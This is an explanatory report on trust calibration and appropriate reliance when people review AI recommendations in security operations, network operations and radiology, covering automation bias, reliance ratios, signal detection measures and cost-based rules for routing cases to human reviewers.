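# Trust calibration in human oversight of AI decisions in cybersecurity, telecom and healthcare

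## Trust, reliance and the decisions at stake in three sectors

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system, and their reliance on it, to its reliability on the task at hand. Researchers developed the idea while studying autopilots, ships and factories, where people supervised machines that worked well most of the time. It now applies to cybersecurity, telecommunications and healthcare, where AI systems recommend decisions and sometimes carry them out while a person remains answerable for the result. Regulators call that person's role human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, takes the term to mean that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes.

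In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, an AI system has flagged a laptop in the accounts department and recommends cutting it off from the network. An analyst has to accept or reject the recommendation. An employee loses an afternoon's work if the analyst accepts a false alarm, but an intruder keeps access to the network if the analyst rejects a correct one.

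An engineer in a network operations centre (NOC), the team that monitors and repairs a telecom operator's network, is looking at an AI-proposed routing change that would send traffic around a congested link. Deutsche Telekom is extending AI agents from its radio network to its whole network but keeps human approval for critical changes, as Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*.

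A radiologist opens a chest scan on which an AI has drawn a box around a small shadow. The radiologist has to decide whether the shadow matters and how carefully to examine the rest of the image, where the AI has marked nothing.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

Each of these people is a reviewer who accepts, changes or rejects an AI recommendation, and can err by following bad advice or refusing good advice. The standard names for these errors come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which managers and designers automate a job without regard for how people will perform the work that remains. For example, a company might automate its alert handling and leave an analyst to click "approve" several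 hundred times a shift. They expected such abuse to promote both misuse and disuse.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give trust a central place in explaining why people misuse some automated systems and neglect others. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

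Lee and See define trust as an attitude, meaning a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, or what the person does with the advice. Earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, a willingness to take a risk or the risky act itself. Lee and See used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to actions. They treated trust as the attitude in that model.

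The distinction matters in practice because trust does not always lead to reliance, and people can rely on a system without trusting it. Operators may trust a tool but not use it because starting it takes more effort than it saves. They may also follow a recommendation they doubt. The EDPS points out that people hesitate to overrule a system when they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A hospital's survey of its doctors' trust in an AI therefore does not measure how often they follow it.

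Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how capable the system actually is at the task. Lee and See plotted trust against trustworthiness on a graph. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also defined resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. For example, if a radiologist's AI is excellent at fractures and mediocre at lung nodules, one middling level of trust for both could be right on average but too low for fractures and too high for nodules.

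Matching overall trust to an AI's accuracy does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer follows it in 90% of them, choosing at random which to overrule. The final decisions are right only 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the reviewer had always followed the AI, because most of the overruled advice was correct. Appropriate reliance is a more demanding standard that requires the reviewer to follow the advice in each case where it is right and reject it where it is wrong.

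(Engineers also call a model "calibrated" when, of the cases it rates 90% likely, about 90% turn out as predicted. That is confidence calibration, a property of the model. A model can have it while its users trust it far too much.)

Over-reliance can arise from automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. A radiologist shows it when they carefully study a shadow the AI has boxed but read every ambiguous feature as the AI's label suggests. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has worked well so far. An engineer who has approved two hundred sound routing changes and approves the next without opening it is complacent.

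Researchers disagree about how separate complacency and automation bias are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both within one model of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti (2025) chose to use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 newer studies. The distinction still has some practical use, because making reviewers look longer addresses complacency but may not reduce automation bias.

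### Errors of commission and omission

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the analyst isolates a healthy laptop because the AI flagged it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no flag, as when the analyst leaves the compromised laptop online or the radiologist overlooks a tumour outside the box the AI drew.

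Bono (2025) measured both at Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Professional security analysts each worked through 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group had no AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdict on every email, with reasons and a note on how often such verdicts were right. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two to each queue, labeling one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless, with plausible reasons for each.

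Analysts who saw the false all-clear missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. The false alarm made much less difference. Of the analysts who saw it, 54% judged the harmless email malicious, compared with 48% of those working alone. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on omission, because with just over fifty analysts in each group and one false alarm apiece, only a gap of roughly 19 percentage points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

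An explicit all-clear is also advice, so the two errors are hard to separate here. Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. This saves a great deal of time, but analysts would no longer review the threats the agent wrongly clears, 54% of which they caught in the trial.

### Base rates and false alarms

How often an alarm is worth acting on depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The base rate is how common real problems are among all the cases. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a real problem that it misses. If $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ specificity and $b$ the base rate, the share of flags that point to a real problem is

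$$\frac{sb}{sb+(1-c)(1-b)}$$

The share of a screening system's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of real threats. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a true attack. At that rate, a million alerts would include 100 real ones. A system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 99 of them but also flag 9,999 harmless alerts, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. If the same system screened the emails in Bono's trial, of which about 12% were malicious, about 93% of its flags would be correct.

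The same system can therefore deserve quick agreement in one queue and heavy scepticism in another. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because an analyst in that large SOC who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. Most of the alarms are then false, and people stop using the system.

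### How the three decisions differ

The three reviewers face the same two kinds of error under very different conditions. Four features have the most influence on whether a reviewer can learn how far to trust the system and on how much harm a mistake does. The entries below describe typical cases.

| | Isolating a laptop | Approving a routing change | Reading a marked scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the right answer becomes known | Hours to months later; never, if nobody investigates | Often within minutes, though some faults stay hidden | Days after a biopsy; months or years after a missed finding |
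| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Minutes in an outage, days for planned work | Minutes, with more urgency in emergencies |
| Whether the action can be undone | Isolation can; theft of data cannot | Usually, unless the change cuts engineers off from the equipment | A report can; surgery or a late diagnosis cannot |
| Whether an adversary chooses the cases | Yes | Rarely for faults, yes for attacks | Not in ordinary practice |

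People correct their trust in an AI by seeing how its decisions turn out, and this feedback differs across the three sectors. Network engineers get the clearest feedback because they can see whether traffic flows after a change. A radiologist who agrees that a scan is clear may never hear about the patient again. In security, it can be hard to establish the right answer. Bono needed expert graders and security researchers to determine which of 93 emails were malicious. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved.

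Reviewers can check only as much as their time allows, whatever the written procedure requires. Analysts in the phishing trial spent under a minute on each email, with or without the agent. The time available varies more in medicine. A screening scan can wait for a careful second look, while hospitals judge AI for stroke triage partly by how quickly patients transfer to a hospital that can treat them.

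Which error a reviewer should fear more depends partly on whether the action can be undone. Isolating a laptop is easy to reverse, so an analyst with a real doubt can reasonably isolate it first and investigate afterwards. A bad routing change can be harder to reverse, because it may cut the connection engineers need to restore the old configuration. Either error by a radiologist can do lasting harm, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer can grow for another year.

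A good track record is a weaker guide to an AI system's future performance when there is an adversary. Ndichu and colleagues describe how attackers can shape an attack so that it looks harmless to the AI and still works. A system that was right about last month's alerts may therefore fail on attacks since designed to evade it. In healthcare, tumours do not adapt to the detector, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can also make an old record misleading. Telecom falls between the two because most faults are not deliberate, but networks are also attacked. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that frontier AI models are exposing new security risks just as operators push to run their networks with AI agents.

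### Uneven evidence

Medicine has by far the most research, including randomised trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86 of which compared people working with AI against people working without it. Most studies measured short-term performance on a task. Few measured patient outcomes, as one randomised trial of decision support for asthma did by counting flare-ups. Results favoured the AI-assisted side in 121 of the 140 studies, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an average effect, partly because many of the studies took place in controlled settings. Only 57 studies measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking people about it, which measures their attitude but not their reliance on the AI.

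Cybersecurity research relies mostly on simulations, interviews, surveys and tests of software on public datasets. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues examined, nine used real SOC data or a working deployment. Microsoft ran two randomised trials of its own products, Bono's and an earlier one with 149 novice analysts.

The field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts in a working SOC who were suspicious of an AI assistant's reports until they could check its lookups against screenshots. They changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught a few errors. However, the assistant had no official approval and analysts used it at their own risk, so they might become less cautious if management endorsed it.

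Telecom has the least evidence, mainly certification results and incident reports. The best recent exception is a case study by Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* They gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a large demonstration network for the 2025 edition of Interop Tokyo, an annual trade exhibition. The engineers scored fewer than one in ten of the chatbot's answers and rated 68.1% of those as helpful, and there was no comparison group. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed. It could run commands on live routers to inspect them, but Nakamura and Eguchi had switched off its ability to change configurations for fear of disrupting the network, so no engineer had to decide whether to let an AI reroute live traffic.

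## Measuring whether people rely on AI at the right times

To measure appropriate reliance, evaluators need to know what the AI advised, what the reviewer decided and what the right answer was in each case. Many evaluations collect less than this. Some count how often reviewers agree with the AI, without checking which answers were right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists this agreement rate among the usual behavioural measures of trust. Others ask reviewers how much they trust the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still uses a single overall rating of this kind, even though calibration relates trust to what the system can do.

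### Why agreement and trust scores mislead

How often people accept an AI's verdicts does not show whether they overrule the right ones. Suppose a SOC reports that its analysts accept 95% of an AI's verdicts, and that the AI is right 95% of the time. The analysts may have overruled every wrong verdict and no others, or they may have overruled one verdict in twenty at random, which would catch only 5% of the errors.

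Trust questionnaires have a different weakness because people may trust wrong advice less and still accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional patient cases each. Every case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether the advice was right, and gained or lost ten points, only after giving these answers.

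The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice, but participants still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (about 16%). Those figures become 52% and 13% without the 50 decisions counted as rejections because the survey recorded no answer within 45 seconds. On average, these clinicians could tell good advice from bad a little, as the questionnaire alone would suggest, but the gap in trust was only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the ratings for right and wrong advice overlapped heavily.

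The comparison is between group averages, so it does not prove that anyone knowingly accepted advice they distrusted. The AI was also right less than half the time, which is unrealistically poor, and its right and wrong recommendations were for different patient cases.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust does not consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. There is very little evidence for that conclusion, since only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next.

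Choudhury and colleagues recorded behaviour as well as trust, but they did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. Their results therefore can't show whether a nurse who accepted a wrong recommendation abandoned the right answer because of it, which is a problem with reliance, or never knew the right answer, in which case medical training might help.

### The two reliance ratios

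Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by having people answer twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. They look only at cases where either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both, because when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show which of them the person relied on.

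They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the person's own mistakes that they corrected when the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, person switches}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the person's right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, person holds}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

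Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who relied on it perfectly would score 1 on both, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical ideal.

Here is an invented example with 200 yes-or-no cases, in which the reviewer never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| First answers | Cases | After seeing the advice | Right in the end |
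|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | Keeps the answer | 130 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| AI right, person wrong | 40 | Switches in 28 | 28 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds in 8 | 8 |

RAIR is 28/40, or 0.70, and RSR is 8/20, or 0.40. This reviewer accepts most of the AI's correct advice after making a mistake, but also gives up most of their own correct answers when the AI wrongly disagrees. Alone, the person is right in 150 cases (75%) and the AI in 170 (85%). Together they are right in 166 (83%).

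The reviewer's final answer matches the AI's in 180 cases, so the agreement rate is 90%. Almost any quality of judgement could produce that rate, because it shows only that the reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 40 of the 60 cases where they initially disagreed. If the AI had been right in all 40 of those cases, the pair would have scored 95%. If the reviewer had switched in all 20 cases where their own answer was right, and in 20 where the AI was right, the pair would have scored 75%, the same as the reviewer alone.

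Scoring final answers against the AI's correctness, without recording the reviewer's first answer, is better than measuring agreement alone, but it doesn't show whether the AI changed the reviewer's answer. Scored this way, the reviewer followed right advice in 158 of 170 cases, or 93%. The figure is high mainly because the reviewer had already reached the same answer in 130 of those cases. The method also counts the ten cases that both got wrong as over-reliance, although the reviewer would have got them wrong without the AI.

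Both ratios are necessary because an interface change can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A single combined score can hide such a difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without).

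Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, so they usually kept their first answer whether the AI's advice was good or bad. Part of this may come from the method, because people may anchor on an answer they have already given. Earlier research also suggests that answering first reduces over-reliance. The ratios therefore describe people who answer first, and may understate over-reliance in workplaces where reviewers see the AI's verdict as soon as they open a case. To avoid this problem, Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's first answer from data on how people handle similar cases unaided.

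The RSR of 0.40 in the example is also imprecise because it rests on only 20 of the 200 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. As an AI improves, cases where it is wrong and the reviewer is right become rarer, so a hospital must review more cases to measure RSR, which is probably the ratio it cares about most.

### Overriding advice as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to describe how human reviewers detect errors in AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer flags an output as wrong. The same approach can be applied to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

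Applied to AI advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. The impression varies from case to case, but tends to be stronger when the advice really is wrong. The reviewer overrides the AI when the impression passes a threshold. Overriding wrong advice is a hit, and overriding right advice is a false alarm. If $H$ and $F$ are the rates of each, then

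$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28.

A reviewer who overrides 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice has a $d'$ of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains $d'$ as the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. Here, wrong advice seems on average 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious to the reviewer than right advice. A reviewer with a $d'$ of zero could not tell the two apart.

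The same reviewer's $c$ is about 0.38, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means the reviewer needs more than neutral evidence before overriding, and so leans towards accepting the advice. With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would override about 82% of wrong advice, but also 18% of right advice.

As a group, the clinicians in the vignette study had a $d'$ of about 1.0 and a $c$ of about 0.5. They were considerably worse than the imaginary reviewer at telling right advice from wrong, and slightly more inclined to accept it.

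A lean towards accepting is not necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI work, gives the threshold that produces the best results on average. In terms of AI advice, it is

$$\beta^*=\frac{P(\text{advice right})}{P(\text{advice wrong})}\times\frac{V_{\text{accept right}}+C_{\text{override right}}}{V_{\text{override wrong}}+C_{\text{accept wrong}}}$$

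where $V$ is the value of each kind of correct decision and $C$ the cost of each kind of mistake. The reviewer should override only when their impression of the case is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to arise from wrong advice as from right advice.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and all the stakes are equal, so that $\beta^*$ is 9. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 1.8 should then override only about 38% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice. On yes-or-no cases, this would make about 92% of final decisions right. The reviewer who overrides 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice gets only 88% right, which is worse than accepting all of the AI's advice. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so overriding 10% of it adds more errors than the reviewer corrects.

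The best threshold changes if missing an error is much worse than overriding needlessly. If the stakes are nine times as high when the advice is wrong as when it is right, $\beta^*$ falls to 1 and the neutral threshold becomes the best one. A SOC might reasonably treat an AI's all-clear this way, since a needless investigation takes some of an analyst's time and a missed intruder can do far more damage. An organisation therefore cannot tell whether its reviewers override too much or too little until it has estimated how often the AI is wrong and decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

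Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show that an interface can move the threshold without significantly changing accuracy. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, so a hit meant spotting a theme, not overriding the AI. Some people had no AI, some had recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who had no AI. Their $c$ was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. The exploration tools did not significantly shift $c$.

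People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is too broad for this experiment, because the participants were members of the public who varied in their knowledge of word puzzles. The shift was also not obviously harmful, since people were very cautious at baseline, with a $c$ of 1.16, and recommendations moved them towards neutral. The experiment does show that measuring only accuracy can miss a change in the kinds of errors people make. In a hospital, that change could mean fewer missed tumours and more needless biopsies, or the reverse.

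Small tests need a correction before anyone calculates $d'$. A reviewer who catches all three errors in a short test has a hit rate of 100%, which makes $d'$ infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the total, which gives 3.5/4, or 88%, and to do the same for false alarms.

### Two standards of success

The reviewer in the 200-case example improved on their own 75% but fell short of the AI's 85%. Researchers who tested AI advice on heart sounds propose two standards for success. One is that the pair should beat the AI alone, which this reviewer did not do. The other is that the pair should at least do no worse than the unaided person, which this reviewer achieved.

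Comparing the human-AI pair with the unaided person shows whether introducing the AI was worthwhile, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the human reviewer improves accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues show that the pair beats the AI when the right answers the reviewer keeps outnumber the good corrections they refuse. In the example, the reviewer kept 8 right answers and refused 12 good corrections, so the pair got four fewer cases right than the AI. To beat the AI, the reviewer would have needed to keep their answer in at least 13 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or switch in at least 33 of the 40 where it was right. The pair beats the unaided person when good switches outnumber bad ones, as they do here, by 28 to 12.

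Clinicians showed the same pattern in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026). Across 800 assessments, their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% after they saw a card with the AI's findings. They corrected 99 wrong answers but changed 43 right answers to wrong ones. The card helped particularly with cancers and precancerous growths, where the share that clinicians detected rose from 54% to 75%. But clinicians could have gained much more by relying on the AI, which alone was right for 71.4% of the patients.

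Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. On some tasks that is impossible, however good the reviewer's judgement. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise, the reviewer can do no better than follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average, and the pair then only equals the better one. They accept this point about random errors, and intend their definition for tasks where many of the errors are systematic. In their own experiment, the pairs did not do significantly better than people alone.

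A reviewer can also be worth keeping without beating the AI on average. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, at its fullest, the person and the AI together outperform either alone. A network engineer who slightly lowers average accuracy but reliably stops changes that would cut off a city could be a good overseer by this definition but fail Schemmer and colleagues' standard.

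People using AI should do at least as well as people without it, but an average can hide a serious failure to meet this standard. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with the agent missed the threat it had wrongly cleared far more often than analysts without it, even if the agent helped with the rest of the queue. A useful test therefore applies the standard separately to the cases that could do the most damage.

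### What researchers have measured so far

Research using these measures has not yet produced a settled body of results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them published since 2023. Ten used the two ratios or close variants. Another ten scored only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The remaining two classified all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Eight studies still reported agreement rates, often alongside better measures.

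Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. These counts are a poor guide to whether remedies work. They don't account for the size of the effects, and the influences listed as negative include harder tasks and a bad first impression of the AI, which are not remedies.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The studies were mainly in education, business and leisure. Most looked at one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes over months of work with the same system. Radiologists are also more likely than crowd workers with little knowledge of the task to start with a correct answer that wrong AI advice could overturn, so the ratios and the effects of interventions may not carry over to experts. Nearly all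 the measures assume that advice is either right or wrong. That assumption suits a verdict on an email better than a two-page incident report from a language model, which may be mostly right but wrong about an important detail.

### Is trust the wrong target?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects to trust calibration as a general goal. In its hypothetical example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI's measurement, but that trust had little to do with whether taking the path was a good decision.

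Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and any missing probabilities are knowable. In a large-world problem, some outcomes, or even the goals, are unknown. They argue that trust calibration makes sense only in small worlds, because it needs a correct answer to judge the AI against, a stable measure of the AI's trustworthiness and a fixed set of options. They add that following an AI is just one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience, and a tool that only offers a path to accept or reject doesn't present those alternatives.

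They consider two objections. The first is that people naturally judge decisions by results, so it would seem absurd to call the hiker's choice a success because the reasoning was sound. They concede that this makes their proposal hard to put into practice. The second is that calibration only needs better mathematics, with explicit probabilities and values for each outcome. They answer that such mathematics works only once somebody has settled the options and goals, which is often the hard part.

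The objection applies in all three sectors, but mostly to decisions about what to do. Questions such as whether an email is malicious, whether a shadow is a tumour or whether traffic flows after a routing change have right answers, even if the answers come late. Benk and Sokol name medical diagnosis among the fields where researchers have stretched trust calibration too far, but that is too sweeping for many diagnoses. However, whether a frail patient should have surgery for a slow-growing tumour depends on what the patient values, and which customers to slow down when a network is congested depends on the operator's priorities. The two ratios have no clear meaning for these decisions because nobody can establish which choice was right. Security also lacks the stable measure of trustworthiness that calibration needs, because attackers adapt.

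A more practical objection applies in small worlds too. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. The effects were small, and the researchers measured trust without manipulating it, so other differences between people could explain them. Still, a general increase in trust would probably have this effect, because it doesn't help a reviewer tell which advice is wrong. Lee and See wanted trust to match the system's actual capability in each function, rather than to rise for its own sake, and that goal is much closer to what the ratios measure.

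*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for adjusting trust while people use an AI, takes the approach that Benk and Sokol criticise. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and warns the person when the gap in either direction exceeds a threshold. A gap of zero is little guarantee that the person will rely on the AI correctly in any given case, but the software can calculate the gap while the person works, whereas reliance ratios can be calculated only once the right answers are known. A trust score can therefore give early warning that reviewers have come to trust the AI too much or too little, provided someone later checks their decisions against the outcomes.

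## Deciding which cases the AI handles and which go to a person

An organisation that has measured how often its AI and its reviewers make mistakes can use those figures to decide which cases need a reviewer. It has to compare the downsides of letting the AI act alone with those of having a person check the action first.

### A rule for a single decision

Let $p$ be the chance that the AI's action is right and $W$ the cost of a wrong action. If the AI acts alone, its mistakes cost $(1-p)W$ per case on average. Review costs $R$, which includes the reviewer's time and any harm that happens while the case waits. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let $h$ be the error rate left after review. Automation is cheaper when

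$$(1-p)W<R+hW,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>1-h-\frac{R}{W}$$

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs 200 dollars in lost work, that a review costs 15 dollars, and that 1% of reviewed cases still end in a mistake. The review costs 7.5% of what a mistake does, so the AI should act alone once it has more than a 91.5% chance of being right. At 95%, its mistakes cost 10 dollars per laptop on average. Review would cost 17 dollars, made up of 15 for the analyst's time and 2 for the mistakes the analyst lets through. (All this assumes that $p$ is accurate, and an AI's stated confidence may not be.)

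A core router carries traffic for a large part of a network, so suppose that a wrong change to one costs 2 million dollars. The 15-dollar review is negligible by comparison, so the threshold is about 99%, which is 100% minus the error rate after review. The choice then depends on whether reviewed changes go wrong less often than the AI's unreviewed ones. If the AI gets 0.5% of such changes wrong and reviewed changes go wrong 1% of the time, review adds an average of 10,000 dollars in losses per change.

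The value of $h$ depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. If the reviewer overrides a share $H$ of wrong actions and a share $F$ of right ones, then

$$h=(1-p)(1-H)+pF$$

The reviewer described earlier overrides 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time, so $h$ is 12%. The AI alone is wrong 10% of the time, so this review would not be worth doing even if it cost nothing.

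But that calculation assumes that refusing a good action costs as much as taking a bad one, which is often false. Suppose the same reviewer checks router changes, of which the AI gets 1% wrong. Stopping 70% of the bad changes saves an average of 14,000 dollars per change reviewed. Refusing 10% of the good ones costs about 50 dollars per change reviewed, if each refusal causes a delay worth 500 dollars. This reviewer makes many more mistakes than the AI but is still worth far more than 15 dollars, because most of those mistakes only delay a good change.

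### When a missed threat costs more than a false alarm

The laptop example has the same problem, since it counts only the cost of isolating a laptop by mistake. Leaving an intruder on the network could cost a hundred times as much. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) assigns a cost to human review much as the rule above does, but uses separate costs for a missed problem and a false alarm. It traces the idea of letting a classifier abstain to Chow's rejection rule, which sets out when a system should decline to decide.

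Let $q$ be the chance that the laptop is compromised, and suppose a missed intruder costs 20,000 dollars. The analyst still gets 1% of cases wrong. The SOC now has three options.

| Option | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Leave the laptop online | 20,000q |
| Isolate it | 200(1 − q) |
| Ask an analyst | 15 + 0.01 × [20,000q + 200(1 − q)] |

The AI should leave the laptop alone when $q$ is below about 0.09%, isolate it when $q$ is above about 46%, and ask an analyst in between, so it needs far more certainty to clear the laptop automatically than to isolate it. The threshold for isolating has fallen from 91.5% because an analyst occasionally leaves an intruder in place, and that mistake now does a lot of damage.

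*REFINE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for triaging SOC alerts, sets an even stricter standard for dismissing an alert. People review every alert by default, and the agent may dismiss only false alarms that are safe to close. Its designers look for the instructions that make the agent most accurate while still catching every real threat. They reason that a missed threat is an intrusion nobody has noticed, while a false alarm left open just stays in the queue.

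A SOC can check that condition only on threats it already knows. An agent that missed none of 300 known threats could still miss about 1% of similar ones, and attackers may design new threats that look safe to close. The condition is more cautious than letting an agent close whatever it judges harmless, as Bono recommended after the phishing trial at Microsoft.

A system can also fail to refer rare, dangerous cases to a person. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set will contain the right label in, say, 90% of cases. The system acts when the set has exactly one label and refers the case to a person when it has two or none. However, the 90% guarantee can be met overall when the sets contain the right label for 96% of the common, harmless cases and fewer than 1% of the rare, dangerous ones. The system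 can then clear dangerous cases without referring them. Setting the guarantee separately for each class raised the figure for the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets, ranging from card fraud to mammography.

Singh and colleagues also give a break-even price for review across a whole queue:

$$R^*=\frac{\text{error costs avoided per case in the queue}}{\text{share of cases referred to a person}}$$

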